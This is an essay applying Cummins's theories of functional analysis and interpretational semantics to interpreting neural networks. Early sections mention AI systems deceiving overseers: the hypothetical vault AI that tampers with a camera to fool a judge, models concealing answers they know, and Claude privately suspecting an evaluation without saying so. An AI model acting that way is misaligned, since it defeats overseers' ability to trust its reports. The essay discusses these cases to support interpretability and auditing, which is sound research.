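# Cummins's interpretational semantics and functional analysis as a way of reading neural networks

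## Cummins's question and the problem of reading a trained network

The American philosopher Robert Cummins developed two connected theories about complex systems such as minds and computers. Functional analysis is a theory of explanation. It explains a capacity, meaning something a system can do under suitable conditions, by finding simpler capacities whose organised exercise amounts to it. Interpretational semantics, which he published in 1989, is a theory of meaning. An interpretation maps a system's states to the things they supposedly stand for. The theory holds that a state means what it does because such an interpretation shows the system's changes of state to be an exercise of the capacity being studied. On this view, the states of an adding machine stand for numbers because its movements correspond to addition under a suitable mapping.

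Cummins had the psychology and computer programs of his day in mind, but his questions apply just as directly to artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. Researchers can read every number inside such a network and still not know what the numbers represent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model. One unit pushes the model's output towards the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the unit becomes active does not mention John.

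Anyone with the model's files can look up the exact value of this unit on any prompt and retrace the arithmetic behind it, but that doesn't settle what the unit stands for. It might stand for the word "John", or for a different man on each occasion, or it might stand for nothing and simply make one word more likely. In philosophy, a representation is a thing that stands for something, and its content is what it means. The content of the numeral 7, for example, is the number seven. The question is whether the unit is a representation and, if so, what its content is.

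### What researchers find inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, and each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes the results on. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute from a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at a time. Developers design the training process but do not design the mechanisms it produces. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms.

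Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes its aim as reverse engineering a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers treat as standing for something, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable task. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. They consider a network's decision-making understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets researchers predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better.

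One common tool is the probe, a small separate classifier. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs, label each input for some property, and train the classifier to recover the label from the activations alone. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reviews an experiment that used activations from just after a model had processed a question and before it had produced any of its answer. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, predicted better than chance whether the model would answer a trivia question correctly. Its predictions were worse for mathematical reasoning.

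A probe's success shows that activations correlate with labels, but the network may not use the information the probe picks up. To find out whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal state to see what else changes. Shone and Dunlap, for instance, switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers.

Researchers disagree about how to divide a network into parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and much of the field moved on to patterns spread across many neurons. Two groups reopened the question in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can be described concisely and that their firing is predictable. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts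 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier work had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap also asked what it adds to the model's output. A neuron may therefore appear to have several unrelated meanings or a single coherent one, depending on which of its relations one takes to fix its meaning, and the activations alone don't determine which relation to use.

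Changes in the field's priorities have made this question harder to put off. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, long aimed mainly to explain network mechanisms in full. It now gives more weight to present-day safety work, including detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers can map much of a network's wiring without deciding what any state means, but they have to decide this to report what a model was "thinking".

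### Information that a model's answers do not give

A model may hold information that bears on a decision but leave it out of its answers. Getting that information out of the model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that operates a vault guarding a diamond. The system searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted picture looks good to a human judge. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others produce an equally good picture by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

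To predict the picture correctly in a case of tampering, the system has to take account of the tampering somewhere in its calculation. So in a sense it "knows" about the tampering, and Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report what it knows. Rewarding correct answers in cases people can check is not enough, because a reporter that translates the system's own information can give the same answers in all of those cases as one that works out what a human viewer would believe.

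Experiments on real models have found milder versions of the same gap. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models to judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises, after altering half of the conclusions with one small change of meaning. A model that answered "yes" every time scored exactly 50%. The right verdict could still be recovered from its internal states, and was lost only at the last step, where the model turns those states into an answer. Adding a single number as a correction, fitted on logical structures other than the one being tested, raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 50.0% to 81.0%.

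A model may also conceal an answer it has, which is a different problem from a badly set threshold. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for items the model knew and 0.28 to 0.40 for items it didn't, where chance is 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it had, but fell to the level of an unknown item after researchers removed the knowledge by further training. These results are good evidence of a difference between hiding an answer and not having one.

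It is weaker evidence about what the internal states mean. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) considers a probe that predicts, from a model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ on a question, whether some model's answer will be correct, and splits those activations into two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{public} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{private}$$

The public part reflects the question itself, such as its subject, and is available to any model that reads the question. The private part reflects the particular model, such as whether it retrieved the relevant fact. A probe might succeed using only the public part, by learning that some kinds of question are hard. One can look for this by training a second probe on a different model's activations and comparing the two. Even if the first probe does use private information, the state it reads could mean "this answer is true" or "this looks familiar", or have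 no meaning that a sentence could express, since any of these would help predict a correct answer.

Another method produces the sentences directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions contained signs 16% of the time that the model took the situation to be a test, though it never wrote this. The figure was under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

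That contrast makes it unlikely that the descriptions are noise, and the researchers also looked for support from independent methods. But Anthropic concedes that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows beforehand what an activation encodes. The method uses reconstruction as a proxy for accuracy, and the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Some descriptions mention phrases that the text never contained, such as one about wearing a white jacket. A reader can catch an invented phrase by checking the text, but cannot use the text to check whether a description has invented a suspicion.

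Researchers avoid this difficulty when they plant the content themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to conceal a particular word. To check that the models had learned the word, the researchers asked for hints about it and had GPT-4 score how closely each hint related to it. When nobody has planted the content, there is no known content to check against, so researchers need a general standard for when an internal state has a given content, which philosophers call a theory of content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) urges interpretability researchers to take the existing theories seriously, and it cites a book by Cummins.

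### Cummins's four works

Cummins came to the question of content through his work on explanation. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that a thing's function helps to explain what the larger system containing it can do, and he attacked the assumption that the function explains why the thing is there. He set aside designers' intentions, since the systems for which functional analysis matters most, such as brains and societies, either have no designer or have one whose intentions are a poor guide. A trained network is similar, because people chose how to train it but not what its neurons would do.

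In *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, Cummins (1983) then applied the idea to abilities such as calculating and speaking a language, and argued that philosophers had misdescribed psychology by treating explanation as deduction from laws. His later paper *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* illustrates the point with the McGurk effect, in which a listener hears the consonant that the speaker's mouth appears to be making. Cummins writes that the law describing this effect states what happens but does not explain why anyone hears the consonant.

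Analyzing calculation or speech soon involves states that represent numbers or words, so Cummins needed to explain what it is for a state to represent something. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) proposed interpretational semantics as the answer. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins, 1996) starts again from the problem of error. It separates a representation's content from its target, which is whatever the system is using it to represent on a given occasion, and treats error as a mismatch between the two. It also ties content to structure shared by the representation and what it represents.

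### Asking what representation is for

The 1989 book begins by separating two problems. The "Problem of Representations", in the plural, is the empirical problem of which states of a system represent and how scientists should describe them. The "Problem of Representation", in the singular, is the question of what it is for anything to represent anything. Most technical work on neurons and features belongs to the plural problem, but the "John" neuron also raises the singular one.

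Cummins identified four existing answers to the singular problem. According to similarity theories, representations resemble their objects, as pictures do. According to covariance theories, a structure in a frog's visual cortex represents motion because it fires when something moves in the frog's field of view. On an adaptational theory, a bee's dance means that there are flowers in a certain direction because the occasions when bees found flowers there explain why the dance survived. On functional-role theories, what a state represents depends on what it does within the system. Researchers who label a neuron by the inputs that make it fire are, in effect, using a covariance theory. Those who label it by its effect on the output lean towards a functional-role theory, and would give the "John" neuron a different label.

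Cummins thought it a mistake to choose among such theories in the abstract. His method is to pick a scientific framework, identify the role representation plays in its explanations, and then ask what representation would have to be for those explanations to work. He compares this with asking what space must be like if general relativity is true and explanatory. He chose the computational theory of cognition (CTC), according to which thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols, and mental representations are data structures of the kind found in computer programs. The CTC helps explain a good deal about how physical systems process such structures. It leaves open what makes a data structure a representation and what determines what it represents, the questions Cummins poses in the book's second chapter, *Mental Representation and Meaning*.

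Cummins thought beliefs were the wrong place to start, because most of the data structures in a working theory are not plausible contents of anyone's beliefs. A program that parses sentences builds many such structures, and few people believe anything about them. In 1996 he added that a definition of representation must not rely on meaning, belief or rationality, since cognitive science uses representation to explain these. Under this restriction, the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce may be evidence of what an activation represents, but they cannot be what makes it represent that, because they presuppose that English words already mean something.

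The method also limits how much of his work applies directly to trained networks. Cummins developed his 1989 theory for the computational theory of cognition (CTC), in which the symbols that carry meaning are also the objects that the program computes with. He noted that this is not true of networks whose representations are spread over many units, and he discussed them only in the last chapter. Applying his ideas to a trained network therefore means asking his question again for mechanistic interpretability, where representation seems to serve at least two purposes. It helps explain how a network performs a task, and it is supposed to help an auditor find out what a model has failed to report. A notion of content that is good enough for the explanation may be too weak for the audit.

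This leaves two questions. The first is whether mechanistic interpretability is functional analysis. It resembles functional analysis because it breaks a network into parts and describes what each part does, but Cummins analysed capacities, and a list of a system's parts does not yet explain what the system can do. The second is whether the content researchers assign depends on the observer. If interpretation gives a state its content, someone may have to choose the interpretation. A developer and an auditor who chose differently could then disagree about whether the vault's AI system represented the tampering, and nothing inside the network would show which of them was right.

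## Functional analysis: explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

Biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. Cummins began his 1975 paper by criticizing how philosophers of science had analyzed such statements. Since Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel published their accounts around 1960, almost everyone had assumed that scientists mention a part's function to explain why the part is there. They had also assumed that a part performs its function by having effects that help the system containing it to do something or stay in some condition. On these assumptions, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Cummins thought that nobody had properly defended either assumption.

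### Why the heart is there

Hempel and Nagel held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws and other facts. Suppose a vertebrate is working properly, this requires its blood to circulate, and a heart would make the blood circulate. It does not follow that the animal has a heart, because something else might be moving the blood. The deduction would work if only a heart could do this, but artificial pumps have kept vertebrates alive. Restricting the claim to normal circumstances doesn't help much. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet someone with a healthy right kidney could manage without it.

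Cummins's deeper complaint is that the explanation runs backwards. A heart circulates blood only once it is there, so its circulating blood cannot be what put it there. Cummins suspected that philosophers had mistaken an inference for an explanation. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a biologist who observes photosynthesis in a plant may infer that the plant contains chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis. The first assumption reverses that explanation by using photosynthesis to explain why the chlorophyll is there.

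Artefacts are an exception. "To cast a shadow that tells the time" explains why a sundial has an upright piece, because it gives the maker's reason for putting it there. But if the upright piece were a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people had told the time by it ever since, it would still have that function, but the function wouldn't explain how the stone got there.

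Cummins argued that natural selection doesn't explain the presence of hearts in the way that a maker explains the presence of sundials. His example was the contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water from single-celled freshwater organisms. Some marine species also have one, although they tend to lose water, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both groups. An organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and mutations alter genes regardless of what the resulting structures do. Selection can eliminate organisms with bad genetic plans, but it can't change the plans. Cummins concluded that selection explains why organisms with vacuoles exist, but not why those organisms have vacuoles.

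This is the weakest argument in the paper. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, McClamrock (1993) accepts that functional analysis mainly serves to explain what a system can do, but rejects the claim that functions are irrelevant to why parts exist. Although no heart helped to produce itself, earlier hearts helped their owners survive and pass on the genes for hearts, so what hearts do is part of the reason animals have them today. Mutation explains how a structure first appeared, but its effects can explain why it lasted. McClamrock is right about this, but Cummins doesn't need to claim that functions are irrelevant to why parts exist. A physiologist can explain how blood gets round the body by citing the heart's pumping, whatever the history of hearts.

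McClamrock adds in passing that where there is learning or training, a structure's function might affect the structure of the same individual. This clearly happens in artificial neural networks, where training changes a weight according to how the change would affect the network's errors. What a part contributed earlier therefore helps to explain its present form. The training history is relevant to why training produced a unit, but a researcher has to examine the finished network to find out what the unit now contributes.

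### Which effects are functions

The problem with the second assumption is that parts have many effects that are not functions. Hearts make sounds as well as moving blood, but hardly anyone would call making sounds their function. Hempel counted only effects that keep the organism in proper working order. But a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions, so this explains the functions of parts by the functions of wholes, and we still need to know what the function of a whole animal is.

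Contributing to an organism's health and survival is not a reliable test of function. Some salmon die as a result of reproducing, though nothing is wrong with their sex organs. Adrenaline helps overweight people lose harmful fat by speeding up metabolism, but fat loss is not its function. A test based on the survival of the species handles the salmon, but Cummins objected to it using the example of pigeons. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, or even became a slight disadvantage, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly, and anatomists would still want to know how wings do it.

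Someone could correctly list the effects that biologists call functions without knowing why biologists call them that. Cummins concluded that the reason lies in how scientists explain things. He kept the idea that a function contributes to something a larger system does, but stopped looking for a special class of things the system must do.

### Two ways to explain a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is soluble, meaning that it would dissolve in water. Many other substances would not, so something about salt must account for the difference. Functions involve dispositions too, because a part whose function is to pump must be able to pump. Cummins usually calls a complex disposition a capacity.

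He describes two strategies for explaining dispositions. The subsumption strategy brings the behaviour under a general law. His example is "elevancy", a word for the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. Every such object has less mass for its volume than water has. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. For an object of mass $m$ and volume $V$, in water of density $\rho$ and with gravitational acceleration $g$, the net upward force is

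$$f = \rho V g - m g,$$

which is positive whenever $m/V < \rho$. If someone holds the object down and then lets go, $f$ moves it towards the surface. The explanation uses one fact about the object, its density, and laws that apply to everything.

The analytical strategy breaks a disposition $d$ into simpler dispositions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, which belong to the object or to its parts. Exercising these in the right organisation amounts to exercising $d$. Cummins calls the organisation a program, meaning anything a flow chart could specify. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do one small job and the stations do their jobs in a certain order. Similarly, each symbol in a circuit diagram stands for any component with a certain capacity, whatever its material, and the lines show how to connect the components.

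The two strategies are compatible. Biologists divide an organism into systems, such as the circulatory and nervous systems, and explain what each can do by the capacities of its organs. Ideally they continue until they reach capacities that general laws can explain.

### The definition

The definition builds on the analytical strategy. Relative to an analytical account $A$ of $s$'s capacity to $\psi$, the function of $x$ in $s$ is to $\phi$ if and only if:

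1. $x$ is capable of $\phi$-ing in $s$; and
2. $A$ accounts appropriately and adequately for $s$'s capacity to $\psi$, in part by appealing to $x$'s capacity to $\phi$ in $s$.

The Greek letters stand for verbs.

| Symbol | Meaning | In circulation | On an assembly line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | the containing system | the circulatory system | the whole line |
| $\psi$ | what the system can do, which needs explaining | transport food, oxygen and waste | produce a car |
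| $x$ | a part of the system | the heart | a worker |
| $\phi$ | what the part can do, which helps to explain $\psi$ | pump | fit wheels |
| $A$ | the analysis of $\psi$ into simpler, organised capacities | the physiologist's account | the account of the jobs and their order |

A worker on the line can also whistle and read a newspaper, but these capacities don't help explain how the line makes cars, so they are not the worker's function there. If the line makes two products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to the other. The reference to $A$ allows for this. People leave it out when they talk about hearts because the usual analysis is so familiar. Cummins says that if a psychologist explained a mental disposition by the regular thump of the heartbeat, it would no longer sound odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. Whether this makes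 functions depend on the observer is a question that arises again for content.

Cummins's account depends heavily on the phrase "appropriately and adequately", but he says little about what it means. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, proposes a way to make it precise. Each capacity in the analysis becomes a conditional about what a part would do under certain conditions. In a successful analysis, one part's activity helps bring about the conditions under which another part acts, and a path leads from the conditions that trigger the whole capacity to its exercise. When the heart pumps, for example, the blood can carry oxygen to the capillaries, which can then pass it to the cells. This is a useful test for a diagram of a neural network, because labelled parts with no such path between them would fail it.

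### How much an analysis explains

If any breakdown of any capacity counted, very many things would count as functions under the definition. Cummins raised this problem himself, using the noise of the circulatory system as an example. Each part of the system makes its own sound, and together the sounds form a noise that is characteristic of mammals. The noise throbs because the heart beats, and its tempo can vary because the heart can beat at different rates. This explanation is true and has the outward form of a functional analysis, so if that form were enough, making a throbbing sound would be a function of the heart.

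Cummins answers that analyses differ in how much they explain. An analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated the analysing capacities are than the capacity they explain, the more they differ from it in type, and the more complex the organisation that connects them. The third factor depends on the other two, because it takes more organisation to produce a sophisticated capacity from much simpler ones.

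The account of the noise does badly on all three. A throbbing sound is hardly simpler than a throbbing noise mixed with other sounds, both are sounds, and the parts are organised only in that they sound together. General laws could explain the noise just as well. In the account of transport, however, pumping is much simpler than supplying a body with oxygen and clearing its waste, and is a different kind of capacity. It contributes to transport only because the vessels connect the heart to the lungs and tissues in the right way.

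The gap between a capacity and the simpler capacities that explain it is widest in computing, where an analysis can show how devices that only store ones and zeros solve logic problems. When an explanation depends this heavily on how the parts are organised, it matters less what they are made of. Cummins observes that a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, whereas a bell and a synthesiser that make similar sounds probably do so for quite different reasons.

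He admits that no sharp line separates analyses that support talk of functions from those that don't, and calls this philosophically disappointing. A more serious limitation is that the measures do not test whether an analysis is true. An ingenious account of how a network adds, with very simple parts and an intricate organisation, would score highly on all three even if the network did not work that way.

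### Analysing a capacity and taking a system apart

On an assembly line each job has its own station, so an analysis of what the line can do is also a list of its parts. Cummins warned in his 2000 paper that this match between capacities and parts is a special case, common in artefacts because it makes faults easier to find and repair. A cook's capacity to bake a cake breaks down into capacities to measure, stir and so on, but these are capacities of the whole cook rather than of separate parts inside the cook.

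His other example is multiplying 27 by 32. The method taught in schools is to multiply 27 by 2 to get 54, multiply 27 by 30 to get 810, and add the results to get 864. These steps include multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1 in the tens column, so the capacity to multiply large numbers breaks down into capacities to multiply and add single digits. As far as anyone knows, a person has no component that multiplies 2 by 7. Conversely, many components of a computer, and probably of a brain, have capacities that play no role in any analysis of what the whole can do.

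So a researcher might analyse a network's capacity correctly without finding a part for each step, or describe every neuron correctly without explaining any capacity. But in his 1983 book, Cummins called analysing the disposition only the first step and required a second that shows how the system physically realises it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*. Without the second step, he wrote in 2000, we have no reason to think we have analysed the capacity as it exists in that system.

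There is usually more than one way to do a task, so this demand is a serious one. Cummins imagines two machines that both multiply correctly, one by the school method and the other by repeated addition. The repeated-addition machine takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the other machine's time depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. Cummins calls such a difference an incidental effect. Nobody builds a theory of multiplication to explain it, but it helps to show which method a machine is using. It isn't conclusive, because a third machine could use the school method and delay its answers to imitate repeated addition. Timing would be little help with a network that performs the same fixed sequence of operations on every input, though its pattern of mistakes might help to show which method it uses.

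The 2000 paper contrasts programming a computer with training a neural network. A programmer normally has to know how to do a task before writing a program for it, so the analysis comes before the working system. With a network, the working system can come first, because given enough examples of inputs paired with correct responses, one can train it to do something one has no idea how to do. Even specifying the capacity may be difficult. Good chess players choose different moves in the same position, so no single rule from positions to moves defines good play. Adding numbers is much easier to specify than conversing or giving advice.

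### Too many functions

Critics have often objected that Cummins's definition assigns functions too freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so it seems to have a function. In another example, which Conley takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, rain clouds would have the function of watering crops.

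The three measures allow a partial reply. What the dirt does is about as simple as what it explains and of the same kind, so the analysis has almost no interest. The encyclopedia goes further and attributes to Cummins the view that only researchers' interests separate functions from other effects, but his 1975 text is less permissive. He grants that the heart may have the function of making a throbbing sound relative to some analysis, but denies that the trivial account of circulatory noise is enough to support the claim. In a footnote, he says he can't take seriously the possibility that all such distinctions are arbitrary.

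McClamrock would add a historical condition to the definition. A structure has a function only if performing that function helps to explain causally why the structure can now perform it. This excludes the loss of fat as a function, since obesity probably killed few of our ancestors. It also lets pigeons' wings keep their function after flight is no longer useful, because flight helped earlier pigeons to survive. McClamrock applies the condition to Cummins's example of a hollow left in a rock by a glacier and now used for holy water. The glacier explains the hollow's shape, but the hollow has its place in the ritual because it can hold water.

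McClamrock's condition brings the definition closer to how biologists talk, but it adds nothing to the explanation of how a system works. Suppose two neural networks have the same weights, one through training and the other by accident. Under the condition, only the parts of the trained network have functions. Yet if the trained network can add, so can the other, and the same analysis explains how both do it. Cummins's more liberal notion is enough to explain how a network produces its answers, provided that the analysis is true and not trivial.

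### Parts that fail

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and doctors describe it as failing to perform its function. Under Cummins's definition, a part must be able to do whatever its function is, so this heart has no pumping function to fail at. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), argues that accounts which ignore history cannot deal with such cases. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a historical alternative, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. On this account, a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured hearts for pumping.

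Cummins accepted the consequence. In a footnote to the 1975 paper, he allows that people may say a safety device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't do so, but he takes this to be a remark about what someone intended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Amundson and George Lauder defend him against Neander on how biologists classify a heart that doesn't work. They reply that anatomists can recognise it as a heart by its structure and its common ancestry with other hearts, without assigning it a function.

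Conley argues that Cummins conceded too much, because "capable of pumping" is incomplete until one says under what conditions. A doctor can say that a patient's heart is incapable of pumping efficiently but curable, meaning that it could pump efficiently with treatment. The two statements are about different capacities. Conley's example is a rocket with an empty tank. An engineer who plans to fill the tank in the morning will say that the rocket is capable of launching, but if a villain is running towards the launch button, the same engineer will be relieved that the rocket is incapable of launching.

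To make this exact, Conley separates the conditions that trigger a capacity, $T$, from the conditions that a thing must already meet in order to have it, $B$. Fuel belongs to $T$ for the engineer making plans and to $B$ for the engineer watching the villain. Two capacities belong to the same family if they result in the same behaviour and the same conditions figure in them overall:

$$T_1 \cup B_1 = T_2 \cup B_2.$$

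One member of the family, with triggering conditions $T^*$, serves as the standard. A part is dysfunctional if it has the function but, even at its best, needs something beyond everything in $T^*$ to perform it. A healthy heart pumps efficiently when it receives blood and nerve signals. A failing heart also needs something that restores its strength relative to the blood pressure, such as medication. The same functional analysis covers both hearts, since if the heart needs medication to pump efficiently, the whole system needs the medication to transport materials efficiently.

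This answers the charge that Cummins's definition makes malfunction impossible, but Conley does not say what determines the standard, and allows that it might come from statistics, evolutionary history, a designer's intentions or people's attitudes. The analysis itself therefore still doesn't determine what a part is supposed to do. The word "capable" also becomes very broad, because Conley does not require that anyone could actually bring about the missing conditions. Even a heart that lacks half its muscle might count as capable of pumping, because it would pump if it had the muscle. *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) keeps the link between functions and dispositions but takes the standard from evolutionary history, counting a trait as dysfunctional if it lacks the dispositions for which it was selected.

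Millikan, Neander and others have used malfunction to explain how a representation can be wrong. For instance, a frog's visual system might misrepresent a pellet as a fly by failing to do what it was selected to do. Cummins's 1975 definition of function offers no such standard, so his own theory of content had to explain error another way.

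## How an interpretation gives states their content

A functional analysis has to start from a statement of what the system can do. An adding machine can add, but it is puzzling how any machine could do this. Addition is a relation among numbers that takes 2 and 3 to 5, and numbers, whatever they are, are not states or events in a physical system. Someone can press a button marked "2" but can't put the number two into the machine, and the display shows a pattern of light.

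Cummins takes up this puzzle in *Interpretational Semantics*, the central chapter of his 1989 book. He uses a calculator as his example because the computational theory of cognition (CTC) is a proposal to explain thinking the same way people already explain calculators. If the proposal is right, whatever makes a calculator's states represent numbers also makes a thinking system's states represent things.

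### Satisfying and instantiating a function

Numerals represent numbers and, unlike numbers, can be states of a machine. The input to a typical adding machine is a sequence of button presses: clear, first number, plus, second number, equals. The output is a state of the display. Let $g$ be the function that takes each sequence of presses to the display that follows it. The machine satisfies $g$, meaning that the arguments and values of $g$ are literally states of the machine or things that happen to it. The machine instantiates addition by satisfying a function whose arguments and values represent those of addition. It cannot satisfy addition itself, because the arguments and values of addition are numbers.

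A system can satisfy a function without computing it. For example, a set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings, and the planets satisfy the functions that describe their orbits. To compute a function, a system has to execute a program, as a cook does in following a recipe for hollandaise sauce. The recipe breaks a task that the cook can't do directly into steps that the cook can do, such as adding three eggs to the bowl. Cummins suggests picturing a program as a flow chart in which each box is a function that the system simply satisfies. Each arrow means that one step causes the next, so nothing has to supervise their order.

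Explaining how a machine adds therefore requires explaining how it satisfies $g$ and showing that satisfying $g$ amounts to adding. The first task is an ordinary functional analysis, which need not mention numbers.

### The Tower Bridge

Cummins pictures the second task as London's Tower Bridge, which has two towers joined by a lower and an upper span. The lower span is $g$, which runs from button presses to a display. The upper span is addition, which runs from a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation $I$. One tower leads up from the button presses to the pair of numbers they represent, and the other leads up from the display to the number it represents. There are two routes from the presses to a number at the far end of the upper span. One can go up and then across, by interpreting the presses and adding the numbers, or across and then up, by letting the machine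 run and interpreting its display. The machine adds if both routes always lead to the same number:

$$g(x) = y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad +(I(x)) = I(y).$$

Here $x$ is a sequence of button presses and $y$ is a display. If $x$ is "clear, 2, plus, 3, equals", then $I(x)$ is the pair (2, 3), and the machine must produce a display $y$ that $I$ maps to 5.

The "if" half of the condition also matters because it excludes a box that only displays the buttons someone has pressed, such as "1, 2" or "0, 3". A reader could interpret both displays as 3, but the reader would be doing the adding. The box fails the condition because "0, 3" would stand for the sum of 1 and 2 but would not appear when someone pressed 1 and 2. Subtler versions of the trick meet the condition, and Cummins admitted that he could not define the direct kind of interpretation that would rule them out.

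The same approach gives content to states inside the machine, since Cummins requires an interpretation of a computation to fit its component steps as well as its final result. Suppose a machine adds 27 and 15 by columns. After adding 7 and 5, it must be in a state that makes the next column come out one higher than it otherwise would. This state represents a carried ten because of its place in a process whose steps correspond to column addition. Another machine might reach 42 by counting up from 27 and have no state with that content. What an internal state represents therefore depends on which functional analysis is true of the machine.

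### Reading a scrambled display

Cummins asks readers to imagine an adding machine with crossed display wires. Suppose it has four number buttons, correctly labelled 0 to 3, and a one-digit display. The table shows the digit displayed for each pair of buttons.

| First number | plus 0 | plus 1 | plus 2 | plus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "4" | "7" | "1" | "0" |
| 1 | "7" | "1" | "0" | "9" |
| 2 | "1" | "0" | "9" | "2" |
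| 3 | "0" | "9" | "2" | "5" |

Read in the usual way, every answer is wrong. To recover $I$, start by adding each number to 0. The machine shows "4" for 0 + 0, "7" for 0 + 1, "1" for 0 + 2 and "0" for 0 + 3, so these displays must stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then add 1, 2 and 3 to 3. The machine shows "9", "2" and "5", which must stand for 4, 5 and 6. The complete interpretation of the display is

$$I(\text{“4”})=0,\; I(\text{“7”})=1,\; I(\text{“1”})=2,\; I(\text{“0”})=3,\; I(\text{“9”})=4,\; I(\text{“2”})=5,\; I(\text{“5”})=6.$$

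Seven trials are enough to fix the interpretation, and the other nine test it. For example, 2 + 2 must produce "9", and it does. If it had produced "2", that display would have had to stand for both 4 and 5, and the machine would not have been a perfect adder under any interpretation. Working out $I$ therefore reveals something about the machine.

The display "5" means five to anyone who reads it in the ordinary way, but in this machine it represents six. Cummins argues that displays must have a meaning in the system apart from their conventional meaning, since otherwise it would make no sense to call a display scrambled. This argument is not decisive, because someone might call the display scrambled only because it doesn't help people who read digits normally. But the table shows a stable relation between displays and sums that does not depend on convention, and that relation is all Cummins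 needs to explain why the machine is an adder.

If the buttons had no labels either, the machine's behaviour would fit more than one interpretation. One could read the buttons in reverse, as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and replace the value of each display with 6 minus that value. The entry 0 + 1 = 1 would then become 3 + 2 = 5, and every other entry would also be a correct sum. Cummins accepts that more than one interpretation can succeed. He thinks this is harmless, because a second interpretation does not make the first less successful.

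The procedure also assumes that "9" represents the same number every time it appears. Morris, a philosopher who argued that there are no mental representations, made the related objection that one can define a type of meaningful state in non-semantic terms only by stipulating which of its occurrences should receive the same interpretation. Cummins disputed this and complained that Morris had misread him. The shapes of the digits on a display make it obvious which ones count as the same symbol, but this is harder to decide for the states of a system whose symbols nobody designed.

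### The machine represents numbers because it adds

Cummins thinks it more important that a calculator represents numbers because it adds, though he grants that in a sense it also adds because it represents numbers. An interpretation that maps $g$ onto addition is enough to make the machine's presses and displays represent numbers. In *Interpretational Semantics*, "representation" is just the name for the relation that the interpretation sets up between the elements of $g$ and the elements of addition.

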